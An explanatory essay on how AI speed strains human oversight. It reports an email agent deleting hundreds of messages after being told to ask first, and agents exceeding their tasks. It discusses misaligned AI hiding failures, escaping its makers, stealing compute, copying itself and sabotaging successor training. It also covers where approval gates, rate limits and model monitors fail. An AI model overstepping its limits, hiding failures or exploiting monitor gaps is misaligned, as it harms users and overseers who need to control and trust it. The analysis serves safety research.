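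Speed played a larger part in an accident two months earlier, when Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. She noticed, understood what was happening and decided to stop it while some could still be saved. But Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

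Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked as intended. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction to ask first when it condensed earlier text to save space. Such an instruction is therefore a weaker safeguard than software that prevents the agent from acting until someone answers.

### Officials who don't know who is attacking

Institutions also need to understand an event before they can respond, and understanding it may take them much longer than it takes a driver. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the first part, a cyber attack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second part,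 set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The players' choices in the first part depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly, partly to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly threaten China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would have made the right response much harder.

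The players did identify some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous systems. It didn't know which ones were vulnerable, and private companies, some of them abroad, controlled the equipment. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet connections needed to organise a response.

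The exercise doesn't show how long real investigators would take to identify an attacker, because the organisers withheld the answer. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the scenario assumed that AI agents could take over systems around the world. The exercise is mainly useful for showing why a quick response is not enough. Hugging Face faced the same problem when it first announced the attack on its systems.

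### Asking less often

Since people can't review everything, one remedy is to ask them only about steps that are hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have moved towards this approach. An agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information, and resumes only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. In Amazon's version, the person can also edit the action instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

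Asking a human reviewer to approve fewer actions could catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who gets tired. As a rough illustration based on Anthropic's figures, suppose one system asks for approval of every action, and its tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks only about actions that seem irreversible, which include 60% of the dangerous ones, and its fresh reviewer catches 17% of those. The second system catches about 10% of all dangerous actions, which is still very few but twice as many as the first.

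People seem to pay more attention to bigger and rarer decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it is weak evidence about safety, because a user may reject a plan just because it is inelegant.

An agent that needs approval before irreversible steps stands idle until someone answers, possibly overnight. The method fails if the software misclassifies which steps are irreversible, or if the agent has access that its user doesn't know about, as at PocketOS. Approving each step also doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps to the task. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within the permissions they were given.

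### Slower and reversible actions

A rate limit gives supervisors more time by capping how much a machine can do per minute. In the example above, a limit of two actions a minute would let one person read everything, but the agent would lose 29/30 of its speed. Limiting only dangerous actions, such as deletions or payments, sacrifices less speed because the agent can still read and search freely. If Yue's agent had been able to delete only five emails a minute, she could have reached her computer with most of them intact.

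Rate limits fail when a single action does all the damage, as at PocketOS, and they are useless for tasks that have to be fast, such as emergency braking. They also have to apply to all agents combined, because 100 agents that each delete five files a minute delete 500 a minute in total. The evidence that rate limits work is mostly indirect, such as their use in the LOCKSS archiving system. No experiment comparable to Anthropic's has tested how much they help people who supervise agents.

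Making actions reversible gives people time to catch mistakes without slowing the machine's other work. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay means that the company pays for two more days of storage, and customers with a good reason to erase data immediately have to wait.

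A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. Crane would have had ample time, because his service went down immediately. A less obvious change could go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours, as many intrusions do. A delay also can't undo anything outside the system, such as a leaked password or a crash. Still, the cases above support this remedy more than the others, because PocketOS recovered from a mistake that no supervisor could have stopped in time.

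### Automatic stops

An automatic stop can act before anyone notices the problem. Market circuit breakers are the best-known example, and some agents have similar stops. Claude Code automatically blocks risky actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and hands control to the user. If no user is present, the agent shuts down, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

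The main drawback of automatic stops is false alarms, and stopping can be dangerous. Halting a coding agent wastes some time, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how the machine can stop safely. An automatic stop also fails if the damage never crosses the limit that triggers it, or if a single action is enough to cause the harm.

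The mechanism must also work when the machine doesn't respond to messages. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Yue's screenshots, which show her pleading with the agent to stop while it kept deleting her email. A separate switch that cut off the agent's access to her email would not have depended on it reading or obeying her messages. Trading halts have had mixed results, and agents have no single measure, like a share price, that shows when something is going wrong.

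### Machine monitors

A machine monitor can check every action because it works at the agent's speed. Claude Code uses a language model as its monitor. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions that look suspicious. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves.

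In the study with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Clearly dangerous commands are an easy test, though. Anthropic's earlier trial used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the researchers examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. If a user says "clean up", it is hard for anyone else to know how much they want deleted.

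Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, possibly for different kinds of work, and a language model graded the harm.

The monitor uses computing time and sometimes blocks harmless work. In Anthropic's trial, the monitor's quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. For an agent taking 60 actions a minute, that would be about five false alarms a minute, more than twice what one person can review. The slower second stage left 0.4% of harmless actions flagged, or roughly one false alarm every four minutes. A monitor can therefore reduce the actions to a number a person can follow, but that person never sees the harmful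 actions it misses.

A monitor can also share the weaknesses of the machine it watches. Claude Code's monitor is another Claude model, so the two may misread an instruction in the same way, much as two Patriot batteries mistook the same jet for a missile. A model from a different company might be less likely to make the same errors, but it may have learned from much of the same text.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study gives some reason to doubt that they will do this well, at least after fifty other requests that day. They would be more likely to do it well if such requests were rare and explained what would change, and if they had enough time to check.

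## Would speed make a misaligned AI more dangerous?

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. For example, a coding agent might learn to hide its failures because doing so earned higher scores in training. Some writers on AI risk argue that speed would make such a system much more dangerous, even if it reasoned no better than a person. Others reply that the system would spend most of its time waiting for slower events in the world.

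### A dispute about AlphaStar

In a 2022 debate on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter discounted AlphaStar's wins at StarCraft because the game partly tests dexterity, concentration and endurance. Even the version with an action limit never misclicked and never missed anything important that it could observe. The commenter accepted that speed might matter a great deal, but wanted people to argue for that directly instead of presenting a fast machine as an intelligent one.

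The reply was that people are also slower than computers in the physical world and make kinds of mistakes that computers don't, so the advantage "seems to generalize to being a threat in general". On this view, any kind of superiority is dangerous, whether or not people would call the contest fair.

The reply is right about fairness, since an attacker doesn't have to accept a handicap, but its assumptions about the physical world are too strong. AlphaStar missed nothing because the game software gave it exact data, and it never misclicked because its commands went straight to the game. A drone or a car has to estimate what is around it, and the Uber car in Tempe spent more than five seconds repeatedly misjudging what it had detected. Language models can pursue a much wider range of goals than a racing drone, but they respond slowly in live tests and often make mistakes.

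The reply is much stronger for computer networks. A program that attacks a server also gets exact data and sends commands that take effect as written, so it keeps most of the advantages that AlphaStar had.

### Minds that run faster

The better-known arguments are about fast thinking rather than fast reactions. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superhuman intelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice can't.

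Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a *whole brain emulation*, a detailed simulation of someone's brain on a fast computer. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes him as writing that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than the brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years at human speed. At a million times human speed, one working day would equal a thousand years. Bostrom also imagines that a friend's falling teacup would seem to such a mind to take several hours to land. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-metre drop would seem to take about 75 minutes.

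Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, warned in a 2008 chapter that an AI runs on a different timescale, and that by the time you finish thinking that you should do something, "you have already lost". The chapter considers an AI that has both fast thinking and *molecular nanotechnology*, machinery that can build things atom by atom, which would let the AI act quickly as well. Without such machinery, it would have to work through ordinary factories, laboratories and people.

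Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the difference in speed with a slow-motion video of a crowd that hardly seems to move. He asks people to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions millions of times faster than humans do. He argues that people would look like plants or rocks to such systems. Critch has tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the video to roughly half of them. Those who watched it spent considerably more time thinking of ways things could go wrong, though the video's persuasiveness doesn't show that it is accurate.

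Critch's figure of 10 million comes from comparing how often transistors and brain cells can fire. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar comparison in a passage Harms quotes from their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times.

This comparison is misleading because one tick of a processor's clock does very little. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a common AI chip takes about 30 ticks just to read from or write to its fast L1 cache. At 120 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the speed Gemini 3.8 Flash reached in Gomoku, a chip with a billion ticks a second goes through about 8 million ticks for each one.

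Comparing finished work gives a much smaller ratio. That model wrote about 45 times as many words per second as an advanced typist. Even that figure may overstate the model's lead, because it ran out of time before choosing a move that a person could have made after thinking for a few seconds.

Critch's video illustrates the speed advantage of current models better than his figure of 10 million times does. He describes the video as slowed by about 100 times, but a reader calculated from the frame rates that it was slowed by about 26. Current models already write faster than people by a factor in that range, but they are nowhere near 10 million times faster.

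### Reactions, thoughts and copies

Arguments about "fast AI" often combine three abilities that have different limits.

| Ability | Most useful for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reactions | Acting before a person can respond | Sensors, motors and errors in perception |
| Fast thinking | Long reasoning in which each step depends on the last | Missing information and waiting for results |
| Many copies | Work that divides into separate parts | Coordination, shared mistakes and computing power |

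A system can have one of these advantages without the others. A racing drone reacts in milliseconds but can't plan an attack on a bank. A language model can think through such a plan faster than a person but may take several seconds to click a moving button.

Many copies can do more work, but they can't always finish a single job sooner. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide also notes that companies and governments are often slow compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can react at once to a theft, but the company may need months to change its procedures.

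The history of science gives some reason to doubt that progress grows in proportion to the number of minds working on it. A commenter on the guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of noticing and spreading good ideas among so many people. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment had to be much harder than the one before. Copies of an AI might share ideas better than scientists do, but they would face the same hard problems.

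Copies would be especially useful for dealing with people. In the discussion of Critch's video, one reader imagined an AI that phones thousands of people at once, considers every sentence from several angles before saying it, earns money from online jobs and hires staff who have never met their employer. Another replied that thousands of strange phone calls would alert people, and that after persuading someone, the AI would still have to wait for them to act. Both points seem reasonable. Each conversation would take as long as the human needs, but the AI could hold many at once.

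### What a fast mind has to wait for

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised the belief that faster thinking brings progress, calling it "thinkism". The objection is that many tasks include steps that thinking can't shorten. Bacteria take time to grow, concrete takes time to set, and a container ship from Shanghai takes about a month to reach Rotterdam. Moving things faster also takes much more energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A drone flying 100 times faster would need 10,000 times as much, even before counting air resistance.

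Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers, shows how much these steps matter. If a share p of a task becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent thinking and 10 are spent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, so the project is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than 10 times faster.

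| Share of the task that gets faster | Overall speed-up if that share runs 100 times faster | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but a fast thinker could often change it by replacing some experiments with simulations, choosing the remaining ones better or running them all at once. In the example, cutting the waiting time from 10 days to two would raise the overall speed-up from 9 to about 34. The law therefore limits the speed-up for a fixed plan, but it doesn't show how much better a plan a fast thinker could find.

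Fast thinking also can't supply missing information. An AI that doesn't know whether a company keeps an offline copy of its data could think for a thousand subjective years without finding out. It has to look, and it may be detected when it does. People could also plan their response in a room without electronics. One of Critch's readers thought this would offer little protection, because the opponents of an AI that thinks 100 times faster than they do would be like a side in a war that can use its secure meeting room only about four days a year.

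Computing power is another limit, because chips used to speed up one copy of an AI can't run other copies at the same time. An AI that had escaped its makers would also have to pay for computers or steal access to them, and heavy use could attract attention. A misaligned AI inside a large company's own data centre is therefore more worrying than one that has escaped to rented machines, since it might already have the hardware it needs.

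### Harm without physical steps

Some harmful tasks involve almost no waiting for physical events. For example, an AI could steal passwords, copy its own software to other computers, transfer cryptocurrency or sabotage the training of its successor. For these tasks, p is close to 1, and a large increase in the AI's speed can speed up the whole task by almost as much.

Extra speed helps an attacker only until it can act faster than defenders respond, and many intruders already go unnoticed for weeks. A misaligned AI that wants to stay hidden might even act slowly, because a sudden burst of activity is easier to notice.

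Speed could matter much more when the AI attacks many victims. Suppose defenders around the world learn about a new attack 24 hours after it first happens and can then block it. An attacker that needs two hours per victim and attacks one at a time would reach 12 victims before then. An attacker that is 100 times faster would reach 1,200, as would 100 copies of the slower one working in parallel.

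The argument that speed alone makes a misaligned AI more dangerous is most plausible for attacks on software, and much less plausible for plans that need factories or armies. But attacks on software can have effects beyond it, because software runs power stations, hospitals and payments. An attacker could do physical damage without building anything, by using equipment that people had already connected to a network.

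### Sixty hours on HAWK

The 2026 attack on HAWK is a good test of this argument because the work was almost entirely digital. HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a method for checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers wanted it to be secure against quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew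 the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK hides its secret key in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack, as explained by Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, has three steps:

1. Use the public key to calculate a smaller lattice that contains information about a hidden symmetry of the key.
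2. Find the shortest vectors in this smaller lattice, which reveal the symmetry.
3. Use the symmetry to recover a working key.

Claude's main contribution was finding a symmetry that nobody had exploited. The second step used a 2023 method from Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, and the third used a 2025 method from Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles. Van Gent said afterwards that only one modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

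People were also about to make progress without Claude. On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* to a cryptography archive. The paper describes another improved attack. Both attacks reduce the number of dimensions in which the attacker has to search for short vectors. The difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the differences below are large.

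| Attack on HAWK-512 | Dimensions to search |
|---|---|
| Ducas's 2023 method, applied directly | 513 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 385 |
| Claude | 257 |

Claude's attack was clearly stronger, and it came earlier than the dates suggest because Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about it in June. Claude therefore led the human researchers by at least a month, but by much less than comparing 60 hours with two years would suggest. Reviewers also worked on many other things during those two years, and van Gent and Pulles's method wasn't available for all of that time.

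The attack also weakened HAWK less than some descriptions suggest. Anthropic wrote that it effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. The number of dimensions does fall by about half, but recovering a HAWK-512 key still takes an estimated 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰, which is far too many to carry out. Claude's program did recover keys for HAWK-256, the smallest version, in a few hours on one server.

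In Anthropic's other result, the bottleneck was instead human checking. Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If discovery took one week and checking took four, instant discovery would shorten the project only from five weeks to four.

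This delay protects scientists from false results but wouldn't necessarily slow down an attacker. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack much more easily, by running the program and seeing whether it recovered a key. A misaligned AI that found a working attack on a real system could check it the same way, without needing to convince a reviewer.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Speed could also make misalignment more dangerous before any AI attacks anyone. If AI systems help build their successors, new models could arrive faster, leaving researchers less time to find out what goals each one has learned. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully automates its own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. Rare cases of misalignment might then become more frequent and harder to understand from one model to the next.

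AI has made writing code much faster. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Claude made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October securities filing reported by Infobae.

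But more code doesn't mean that research speeds up by the same factor. Thomas Kwa of the research organisation METR, giving his own opinion, considers what happens if coding and other work have to grow together. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If coding then takes no time, they can do twice as much of the other work, so they need only twice as much code. Kwa's reasoning implies that an eightfold increase in code could reflect eight times as much useful work only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time. Otherwise, some of the extra code is probably for things that weren't worth programming before, such as tests of less promising ideas.

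Figures for research itself are lower and less certain. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, based on ratings by the company's own models (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. If the share measured time, and the work Claude led became instantaneous while everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

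An outside assessment gives a larger figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly that month as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

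In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

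The two companies may use AI to different degrees, but they also measured different things. Google's result relied partly on a steady rise in an internal index of its models' abilities. That index could rise steadily even while research sped up, if each improvement was becoming harder to find. Together, the reports suggest a modest acceleration that varies between companies, and they do not support estimates of thousands or millions.

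Even doubling the pace of model releases could make safety work much harder. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and needs four months to test one properly. If it starts releasing models every three months and testing still takes four, the tests will finish after the next model is in use. The company then has to delay releases, test less thoroughly or speed up testing, perhaps by relying on AI to evaluate the models.

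### Where skill and speed can't be separated

It is tempting to ask whether Claude broke HAWK because it was skilled or because it was fast, but the result can't answer this. When a problem takes many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success,

average time to success ≈ time per attempt / (number of copies × chance of success per attempt)

If each attempt takes 10 hours, ten copies work at once, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the average time to the first success is 50 hours. Doubling the speed, the number of copies or the chance of success reduces this to 25 hours. Someone who knows only the average can't tell which of the three changed.

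Skill, speed and the number of copies probably all contributed to the HAWK attack. Claude needed skill to understand difficult mathematics, and it worked through a large literature quickly. Several copies also worked together, and after one rejected the key idea too early, another found a way to make it work. In the AES project, Claude produced about a billion tokens in roughly a week. At 120 tokens a second, one copy would have needed 96 days, so if Claude wrote at about that speed, about 14 copies must have been running at once, on average.

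A few measurements come closer to separating skill from speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Writing faster wouldn't by itself improve this score, though a fast model can consider more options before it answers.

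Speed can't replace a skill that a model completely lacks. If the model has no chance of succeeding at a task, a million copies of it will also fail. But once it can succeed even rarely, anyone who can afford more computing power can make it succeed often by running more attempts. Limiting computing power would then help, but less so with each new model that needs fewer attempts.

Anthropic could separate the causes better by giving an older model the same $100,000 to attack HAWK, or by giving Mythos Preview the same budget but only one agent. The models would have to date from before July 2026 and work without internet access, because otherwise they might have the published solution in their training data or find it online.
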